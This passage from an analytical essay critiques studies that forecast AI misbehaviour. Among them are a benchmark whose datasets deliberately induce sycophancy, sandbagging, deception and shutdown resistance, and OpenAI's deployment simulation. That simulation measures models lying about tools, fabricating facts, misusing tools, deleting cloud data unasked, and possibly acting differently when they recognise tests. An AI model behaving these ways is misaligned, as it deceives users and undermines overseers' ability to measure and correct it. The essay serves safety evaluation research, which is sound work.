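The system's lead is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the system missed at most one of the 22 pairs that the experts got right. If it missed one, it got only 8 of the other 23 pairs right. If the two sides' errors were unrelated, it would have missed about 8 of the 22, and the p-value would be about 0.21. So 45 pairs are probably too few to support the headline comparison. The system may well be better than the experts, and the best estimate of its lead is 16 percentage points, but a lead this size could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues nevertheless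 cite the study among work showing that language models "can match or exceed humans" at judgemental forecasting.

The results on the 45 pairs also do not rule out that experts have some skill, because a panel with a true accuracy of 60 percent would get 22 or fewer right about 9 percent of the time. The pairs may not have been typical, either. Wen and colleagues describe them in one place as a sample from the test set and in another as a "challenging" subset. The system's accuracy was 13 points lower on them than on the full set, which suggests they were harder than average.

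A larger comparison would take a modest amount of expert time. If the two sides' errors were unrelated, a study would need about 160 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lead of this size. At nine minutes per person per pair, five experts could judge them in about 120 hours of combined work. The test set contains ten times as many pairs as the study would need.

The best expert in each topic scored 60 percent. Wen and colleagues treat this as a ceiling on human performance, because they used the same answers to choose the best expert and to compute the score. Each topic had only about nine pairs, though, and the best of five people guessing at random would score 69 percent on average. Real experts partly agree with each other, which lowers that figure, but 60 percent is still not evidence that some of the experts were good at predicting results.

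The experts also agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. Their individual answers matched their panel's majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. But each person's vote counts toward the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time. The experts seem to have had few shared reasons, right or wrong, for preferring one idea, so a majority vote couldn't improve much on their individual answers.

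One possible reason is that mathematics impressed the experts. On a set of pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea lost, the experts often chose it anyway, and the system did not. This may be a bias, but anyone who gives complexity any weight will score poorly on pairs chosen because the complex idea lost. Showing whether the experts gave it too much weight would require the opposite set, in which the complex idea won.

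The study provides almost no evidence about safety research yet. Alignment was one of the five topics and contributed 6 to 12 pairs, and Wen and colleagues do not report accuracy by topic. Even if they did, the estimate would be imprecise, since six correct answers out of twelve would have an interval from 25 to 75 percent.

The pairs also come from published papers, in which a new method usually competes with older ones and usually wins, because otherwise the paper might not have been published. A forecaster could therefore do well by always picking the newer idea. The fine-tuned system does not seem to do this, since its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea won. Wen and colleagues also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with its baseline method, and it got 21 right. They do not report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines.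 If 12 did, a forecaster who predicted that every new idea would lose would also have got 21 right.

### Ratings before and after the work

Those unpublished ideas seem to come from the same project as *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the experiment that comes closest to a proper test of researchers' expectations. In an earlier study, the team asked expert reviewers to score research ideas from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including expected effectiveness. Human researchers wrote some of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each (19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas).

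The team randomly assigned ideas to researchers within the topics they had said they preferred. This kept the researchers from picking the most promising ideas, which usually narrows the range of forecasts. They could change experimental details but not the method itself. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote up their results in a short paper. Reviewers from a pool of 58 then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The team had preregistered its design and hypotheses.

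| Average score (1–10) | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the work | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas (24) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas by 1.2 points, but after the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored 0.7 points lower. This reversal may be due to chance, since the final difference is not significant when each idea is given one average score (p = 0.27). It is significant only if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, which they are not, because each project received four or five reviews. However, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.8 points more than those of the human ideas, and that difference is significant (p = 0.003).

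For the human ideas, the reviewers' average forecast of effectiveness was almost exactly right, but this doesn't mean they could tell which ideas would work. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few ideas. For example, a correlation of 0.2 over 19 ideas is compatible with anything from about −0.28 to 0.60. Noise will also have weakened the correlations, because a new set of reviewers scored the finished projects. The study seems to offer little evidence that experts can rank such ideas in advance, though it could have missed real skill.

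The early scores were not always forecasts. Many reviewers assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. A high score from this reviewer is little evidence that the idea would work. Once reviewers saw results, nearly all of them considered whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that had rarely come up before. Researchers who want forecasts need to ask for them separately, for example as the probability that the method beats a named baseline by a given amount.

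Some of the drop might instead have come from changes made while the ideas were being carried out. Six of the AI ideas included an evaluation by human judges, which the researchers carrying them out replaced with a cheaper automatic one. In one case, reviewers had praised the planned human evaluation and later criticised its absence. Removing all six ideas did not change the conclusions. Dropouts are a smaller worry. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons, though some may have been more likely to quit because their project was going badly.

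Six of the 43 ideas were about safety, two from humans and four from the AI agent, but the main results do not separate them from the rest. Three of them appear among eight randomly chosen examples. A human idea for imitating unlearning (making a model behave as if it had forgotten something) scored 5.3 overall after being carried out, and two AI ideas for defending models against attacks scored 4.8 and 4.5. All three scored above the average for ideas from the same kind of author. But these scores don't show whether anyone had predicted them, and six ideas are too few to judge the reviewers. All the ideas in the study were prompting techniques, which change a model's instructions but not its training. Many safety techniques work by training, and experts might be better or worse at judging those.

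### Safety ideas without forecasts

A newer, larger study measured how well researchers' own safety ideas work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working on a project from the AI company Anthropic, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented each idea and used it to train a small model three times.

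Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored each idea by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The human ideas covered seven types of failure, and for three of these, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans got one attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say this is not a direct comparison.

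The description of the experiment mentions no estimate from the researchers of how well their ideas would do, so the zeros don't test their forecasts. Someone with eight hours to propose one method will presumably propose one they think has a chance, but a researcher who expected a one-in-ten chance of success and got a zero was not wrong. The experiment also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. This suggests that the human ideas added little as starting points, but it doesn't show what the researchers expected of them.

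The team, which paid its researchers $150 an hour, could have taken a few more minutes to ask each of them how much of the gap they expected their idea to close, and how likely it was to close any. That would have produced 30 forecasts about real safety techniques, each made by someone who knew the subject and each with a measured outcome, though the forecasts would not all have been independent.

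## Forecasts made by models before training

Language models and fitted formulas can easily make hundreds of forecasts, so studies of their forecasts have far more cases than studies of forecasts by human researchers. Few of these studies forecast whether a safety technique will work. Chen and colleagues come closest by forecasting whether a set of training data will make a model misbehave. A developer could use such a forecast to remove harmful data before training, which is a safety technique.

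### The questions

The benchmark AlignmentForecastBench has more than 5,000 questions, each about one combination of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, and 16 types of failure, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and resisting shutdown.

Ten of the datasets each have a deliberate flaw in one subject area. In one, the assistant praises bad business plans. In another, it sandbags by playing down its own ability and giving shallow help with code. GPT-4o wrote these examples, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the intended flaw without looking unsafe to a reviewer. Six more datasets contain harmless questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and flawed examples make up from none to half of the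 data.

The rule for deciding whether a failure has emerged includes a threshold for the model's normal drift:

τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's change on that failure after training on each of the six harmless datasets. The team set K separately for each model, as the smallest value at which no more than 5 percent of held-out harmless results crossed the threshold. A model that shifts a lot after any training therefore needs a larger increase.

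The team held out the five most capable models and nine datasets for testing. Each test case pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset, which resembles the position of a developer who has records from older models and is about to train a new one. However, the 426 test cases cover only about four kinds of data, because six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, one of the two real collections, with different shares of sycophantic examples. The other three are the bad business advice, the sandbagged code help and a harmless health dataset.

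### Four numbers and a formula

The forecaster first has GPT-5 sample 100 to 200 examples from the data, search for patterns and write a report of up to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some raw examples, and rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure. The rating for the failure being forecast is γ. The highest rating for any type of failure is B, which shows how strongly the dataset encourages misbehaviour in general. The other two inputs don't require reading the data. They are α, how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, and b, how often the target model picks the bad answer before fine-tuning.

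A logistic regression converts these numbers into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

Each input is measured in standard deviations above or below its average in the training cases. If every input is average, p is 12 percent. If a dataset is one standard deviation above average on both B and γ, p is 48 percent. If the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average, p is 71 percent.

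γ and B have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. The minus sign on γ is therefore not good evidence that a failure is less likely when the data pushes directly towards it, and dropping γ makes no real difference to the results. B has the largest weight because flawed data tends to cause many failures at once. B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure types that a dataset caused.

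### A moderate gain

The formula's Brier score was 0.134, about 23 percent lower than the 0.173 from always forecasting 22.3 percent, the rate in the test cases (95 of 426). Always forecasting the training cases' rate of 24.6 percent, which does not require knowing the test rate, would have scored 0.174.

The gain is real but moderate, and much of it requires no reading of the data. Forecasting from the past frequency of the failure alone scores 0.153, which achieves half of the improvement. Adding the model's own starting rate brings the score to 0.148. The remaining third or so comes from reading the data, which the formula needs for comparing datasets.

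Chen and colleagues also tested the formula on a version of the test set in which half the cases were failures, and it classified 69.7 percent correctly. If it is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, it would flag about 66 of the 95 failures in the original 426 cases. It would also flag about 100 of the 331 non-failures, so about three in five of its alarms would be false.

Language models did much worse than the formula when they saw only descriptions of the failure and the target model, plus 100 training examples. Across 17 frontier models, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, against the formula's 0.801. Models that forecast their own behaviour after training scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance, though this may only mean that the target models were weaker forecasters in general. Three frontier models improved from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when they also saw how weaker models had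 turned out after training on the same data. A language model fine-tuned on past cases had an AUROC of 0.682 and a Brier score of 0.165, only slightly better than the constant answer's Brier score.

The comparison may slightly favour the formula. The language models' prompt explained the drift threshold in words but didn't give its value, while the formula was fitted to labels that already reflected it. The formula's task may also have been easier than it would be with flaws that nobody planted. The deliberately flawed datasets included only examples in which GPT-5 recognised the flaw, and GPT-5 also wrote the reports on which the ratings depend.

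### Filtering data by forecast

Chen and colleagues next used the forecasts to clean training data. In each round, the forecaster predicts which failures the data will cause, and a language model deletes examples that show those failures. The process stops when no forecast exceeds its normal level. It removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations.

They then fine-tuned four models on the cleaned data and repeated the multiple-choice tests. Of the four approaches compared, filtering by forecast led to the smallest increase in bad answers on every model, although it tied with an ordinary filter on one. On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the average increase fell from 2.05 to 0.92 percentage points, but on the other three models the reduction was only 0.04 to 0.26 points. On GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better than the forecast filter. The filter helped more when there was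 more to remove. When a tenth of the examples were sycophantic, it cut the increase by 26 percent on one model and 59 percent on another.

The behavioural audits of GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit from filtering the fine-tuning data. In conversations of up to 30 turns, the average rating for worrying behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. In 10-turn conversations, filtering made no improvement.

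One explanation is that the formula learned to predict multiple-choice answers, which are only a proxy for behaviour in a long conversation. Another is that ordinary UltraChat data contains too little harmful content for any filter to make a visible difference. The audits can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some labels also record very small changes. Of the failures that emerged after training on data other than the harmless sets, 15 percent were increases of less than one percentage point. If only increases above two points count, the formula's Brier score improves to 0.118. But failures are then rarer, so the constant forecast also improves, to 0.154, and the formula's advantage stays at about 23 percent.

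### Forecasts from a model's activations

A dataset can also change a model in ways that no one would notice from reading the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied data that seemed unrelated to a topic but shifted a model's preferences about it. Before training, they ran the examples through the model and averaged its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" They used the answers to forecast how the model would respond after training.

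The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B gave the answer that the data was meant to encourage.

| Target | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Forecast (%) | Error of forecast (points) | Error of "no change" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 16.6 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
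| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| Average | | | | 40.5 | 46.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were good. For Reagan, the method predicted the direction but missed nearly all of the effect, and for New York it predicted a rise, but the preference fell sharply. Four cases with an average error of 40 points are weak support for Wang and colleagues' claim that the method is reliable.

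Their safety results are no stronger. They forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on each of four datasets. The average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. The method correctly predicted an increase for all four datasets, but it ranked both instruction-following datasets above both code datasets, when the measured order was the reverse.

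It's also unclear whether these were forecasts. The result depends heavily on how much of the average activation goes into the model, and Wang and colleagues write that they "select the best result as our prediction" from a range of amounts. If "best" means closest to the measured outcome, the prediction depended on the outcome it was supposed to forecast. A fair test would choose the amount using some datasets and then forecast the results on others.

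Related attempts have had mixed results. *Persona vectors monitoring and controlling character traits* reports that a similar measure predicted well which datasets would produce which traits. The measure is based on how strongly training data activates directions linked to particular traits. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes its attempts to predict changes in values from training data as "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that its approximations may have been too simple.

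### Forecasting the effect of machine-learning ideas

A safety technique is a change meant to improve a result, so it is more like an ordinary machine-learning idea than like a flawed dataset. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to forecast how much various machine-learning ideas, none of them safety techniques, would change a score. The ideas were changes to small programs for eight old contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds.

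Three language models proposed the ideas and wrote the code for them. They aimed to raise the score with half of the ideas and lower it with the other half, which kept the range of outcomes wide. The forecasters saw the current program, its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 ideas and divides each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on the same task.

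The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49. R² is the square of the correlation, so its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Each idea was run only once, so part of what the models failed to predict may have been noise. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

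Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82 percent of the ideas, and Kimi K3 for 69 percent. About 43 percent of the ideas raised the score, so always answering "worse" would be right at most 57 percent of the time. A better baseline is to predict the direction from the intention behind each idea, which the forecasters did not see. This would be right up to about 74 percent of the time, more often than the two weakest models.

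Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and Kimi K3 predicted less than 0.5. The slope of forecasts against outcomes was 0.61 for Opus 5.5, where a slope of 1 would mean that the predicted sizes matched the measured ones.

Someone using the forecasts to predict outcomes needs the slope of outcomes against forecasts. This slope multiplied by the slope of forecasts against outcomes equals R², so for Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. An idea with a predicted gain of 1 will therefore gain only 0.8 on average. The slope is between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models, so all five models' forecasts are too large when used to predict outcomes.

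Both descriptions are correct. The largest outcomes are partly due to things the forecaster couldn't foresee, so even an ideal forecaster underestimates them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of exactly 0.49 in the original analysis, which is lower than Opus 5.5's. The finding that models underestimate large effects is therefore no reason to adjust their forecasts upwards.

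### Choosing between two published ideas

Fine-tuning also helps language models predict which of two research ideas will work better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. The trained model picked the better idea in 77.1 percent of test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the model had to pick the better idea both times to be counted correct, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

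The test ideas were new to the model, but they came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, the best fine-tuned version got 49 percent and GPT-5 got 46 percent. A forecaster with no skill would score 25 percent if it guessed afresh each time, but 50 percent if it always stuck with its choice. The fine-tuned models were consistent on more than 85 percent of the original test pairs. If they were as consistent on the new pairs, they may have had a little skill there or none.

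These scores also need to be compared with simple baselines from the same tasks. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a forecaster can predict many of the scores that programs achieve on a task from statistics about the task, without understanding the particular program.

### When the answer leaks

A language model can also forecast accurately because it had access to the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes information that leaks through the inputs from information stored in the model's weights. Cleaning the inputs doesn't remove the information in the weights.

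*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that information about an outcome can reach a forecaster. Searches limited to pages from before a certain date return pages that were updated later. Stated knowledge cut-offs are also unreliable. GPT-4o has an official cut-off of October 2023, but when its instructions gave the date as November, it produced the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since there were already reports of a possible visit. The question itself can also give the answer away. If a forecaster in 2025 knows that the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" has already been settled, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, a forecaster asked about a published technique can guess that it probably worked.

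It can be hard to tell whether a model made an accurate forecast by reasoning or from memory. One of the Kaggle tasks was to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, and one idea was to add a column showing whether the giver's username was known. Adding the column improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of 2.96, while Kimi K3 had predicted a decline. Opus 5.5 could have reasoned that a known giver means somebody gave a pizza, or it could have remembered public discussions of the contest.

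Chen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they produced the outcomes themselves, so there were no published results to memorize. They did find one small leak, because the harmless health dataset in the test also helped set the drift thresholds. Recalculating the thresholds without it changed 8 of the 426 labels and had little effect on the scores. But the questions and answers are now public, and future language models may be trained on them.

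The safest way to avoid testing a model on outcomes it has already seen is to use only those that appeared after its release. Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper limit on the model's knowledge. Few such outcomes are available for new models. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies forecasts from central-bank statements, instead compares versions of the same model with different training dates to see whether each does better on outcomes that its training could have included. It also warns against using chance as the baseline, because a model that has never seen an outcome may still make an informed guess.

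### What human forecasters can use

Chen and colleagues tested no human forecasters, and the expert panels that compared pairs of AI ideas did no better than chance. However, repeating Chen and colleagues' test with people would take fairly little work. The ratings of the data don't depend on the model, so a researcher would only need to read the 20 training datasets and nine test datasets and rate each for 16 failures. Those 464 ratings would be enough to refit the formula and forecast all 426 cases.

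The method could also help people make forecasts. A researcher can look up how often a failure has occurred before, rate the new data separately, and use a formula to combine the two into a probability. Given the formula's four inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well but gave poor probabilities, and human experts may have the same weakness. Reading the data may not always reveal a problem, though. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, human annotators and language models removed any data that seemed related to the target, so a person reading the rest would have found little evidence on which to base a forecast.

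In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models knowledge drawn from past experiments raised the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes by 0.27. This often helped more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. Human forecasters would probably benefit from such knowledge too, but these studies don't test that.

Forecasters can also wait until training has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first fifth of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. Compared with assuming that the last value would persist, the best model reduced forecast error by 66 percent on smooth curves of training error, and a curve-fitting method reduced it by 62 percent. Adding records of related runs to the prompt cut forecast error by another 39 percent. But none of the methods, including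 the language models, could reliably predict which runs would fail.

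## Predicted and observed failure rates after release

After releasing a model, a developer can compare how often it fails with a forecast. The most detailed comparison so far seems to be Williams and colleagues' test of deployment simulation at OpenAI. They forecast the failure rates of whole models, so accurate forecasts would not show that anyone can predict the effect of a single safety technique. The rates still matter because they show how many failures remain after a developer has applied all its techniques.

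### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast failure rates, the team first draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next reply. (Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early tests.) An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and the team adds any it finds to its list. The team then freezes the grading instructions and counts how often each kind occurs. If 50 of 200,000 simulated replies contain invented tool output, the forecast for that failure is 25 per 100,000. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

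Using real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognize that it is being tested, and recognizing a test might change how it behaves. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9 percent of those from each conventional test in the comparison.

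### The test on four releases

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as presenting invented facts as true. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies. The sample excluded business customers, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, software that calls the models directly, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files.

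Three releases with 20 categories each give 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team reconstructed the forecasts long after release, so only the 20 for GPT-5.4 put the method to a proper test. The team preregistered three hypotheses for them:

- The simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.
- It would forecast them better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
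- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which it describes as before the release. However, the measurement window of 12 to 26 March was meant to start seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The main results are based on these outcome-blinded forecasts.

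The update may have mattered. Williams and colleagues report that the March forecasts did not clearly beat either "no change" (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13), while the April forecasts initially beat the hard prompts clearly (p = 0.006). The team then corrected the miscopied "no change" rate and a mistake in the hard-prompt baseline, both of which had favoured the simulation. The corrections raised the April p-value against the hard prompts to 0.047, and the team no longer counts that result as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

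### Why the results seem to disagree

| Test | Deployment simulation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with observed rates, log scale, 60 pairs | 0.91 | none |
| Direction right, change of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction right, smaller change | 8 of 14 | Hard prompts: 9 of 14 |
| Closer rate for GPT-5.4, change of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | "No change": 3 of 11 |
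| Closer rate for GPT-5.4, smaller change | 3 of 9 | "No change": 6 of 9 |
| Average score for GPT-5.4, 20 categories | no support for a lead (p = 0.66) | "No change" slightly ahead |

The correlation mostly reflects which failures are common in every release, as it did for GPT-5.4 alone.

The forecasts of direction compare one simulation with another. The team predicted whether harassment would become more common with GPT-5.1 by comparing its simulated rate (38.6 per 100,000) with GPT-5's (27.5). The real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4, so the predicted direction was right even though the predicted rate was 45 percent too low. An error that lowers both simulated rates can leave their order unchanged.

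The 92 percent also covers only categories that turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be. A forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly on those categories and well on the rest. Across all 20 categories, it was a strong baseline because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The simulation and the "no change" forecast both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

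The hard prompts were a weaker baseline. They never produced an extremist reply from any of the four models, so they predicted no direction for extremism, which the team counted as wrong all three times. In the other ten cases with large changes, the hard prompts got the direction right seven times and the simulation nine times. Always answering "more common" would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases. To turn hard-prompt results into rates, the team fitted a separate line for each category to only three earlier models. One of these lines predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for help with non-violent crime, but the observed rate was 11.4. On the nine categories that the hard prompts cover, predicting no change would have beaten them by almost as much as the simulation did.

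Even so, simulation seems to be useful for spotting large changes, which is probably what a release decision needs most.

### The calculator-hacking miss

These five categories show the range of results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
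| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the observed tripling in the rate of lying about tools. The largest miss was calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool for sums. Its observed rate, 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, was 21 times the forecast. That is roughly 250 cases in about 700,000 conversations, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A safety team that relied on the forecast could have concluded that calculator hacking was nearly solved.

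Such an error can arise in two ways. Users may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one, or the simulated environment may differ from the real product, for example in how its tools respond. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running one more simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to the openings of its own real conversations. The overall error is then a product:

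forecast / observed = (forecast / new simulation) × (new simulation / observed)

The forecast and the new simulation use the same model and environment, so the first ratio measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures the effect of the environment.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error on calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from generating replies with different software from the real product's. They say they have since fixed this.

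That would be good news, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But two errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, so removing one may make some forecasts worse. The miss on calculator hacking also has a large effect on the method's measured accuracy. For GPT-5.4, the geometric mean error was a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for "no change" with calculator hacking included, and 1.53 and 1.75 without it.

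Coding agents make the environment harder to reproduce. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files or services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the team wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They asked GPT-5.4 to identify the real session in a pair of one real and one simulated. At first it chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. A session can look real to a language model and still produce the wrong failure rate, though the simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 were similar in this test.

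### Later forecasts from the same method

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the method too much to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

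In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the change in measurement. A developer that keeps improving its method needs to keep a working copy of the old one, or it can't build up a record of past forecasts.

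The July card contains two improvements. OpenAI estimated the environment error before release by having the current model, GPT-5.5, reply to its own old conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also forecast changes by comparing two simulations, which removes errors that affect both equally.

The published figures allow a rough test of this correction on GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives a corrected forecast for each of nine categories of forbidden content. The correction lowers the average error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39, compared with 1.63 for a forecast that assumes no change. It seems to help a little, but nine categories are too few to be sure, and they don't include calculator hacking. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, and that forecast most needs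 checking given the miss on GPT-5.4.

OpenAI partly checked the simulation's predictions for coding agents used inside the company. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result still has to be checked against real use.

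### Looking for failures nobody has listed

Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear, because a forecast of known failures is little help if a new model fails in a new way. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind with at least ten cases in the sample of about 700,000 replies. A kind that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would produce 20 cases on average, with only about a 0.5 percent chance of fewer than ten. Even with ten new kinds at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 percent.

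The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as the hypothesis predicted. But the 5 percent figure holds only if the audit never misses a kind with ten or more cases. If it misses half of them, a new kind has about an even chance of going undetected. The only evidence that the audit works is that it detected calculator hacking when the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared. That failure was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

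"Nothing new" is also an easy forecast to get right. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, so someone who always predicted nothing new would have been right about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and wrong only about GPT-5.1. The threshold also allows many failures, since a behaviour just below it would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

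### Checking with public conversations

OpenAI made these forecasts, built the grader and measured the outcomes. The same grader marks simulated and real replies, so if it misses a failure in both, the forecast still looks accurate. Outsiders cannot read the conversations OpenAI used, so they cannot repeat the measurement of real use, but they can make their own forecasts from public data.

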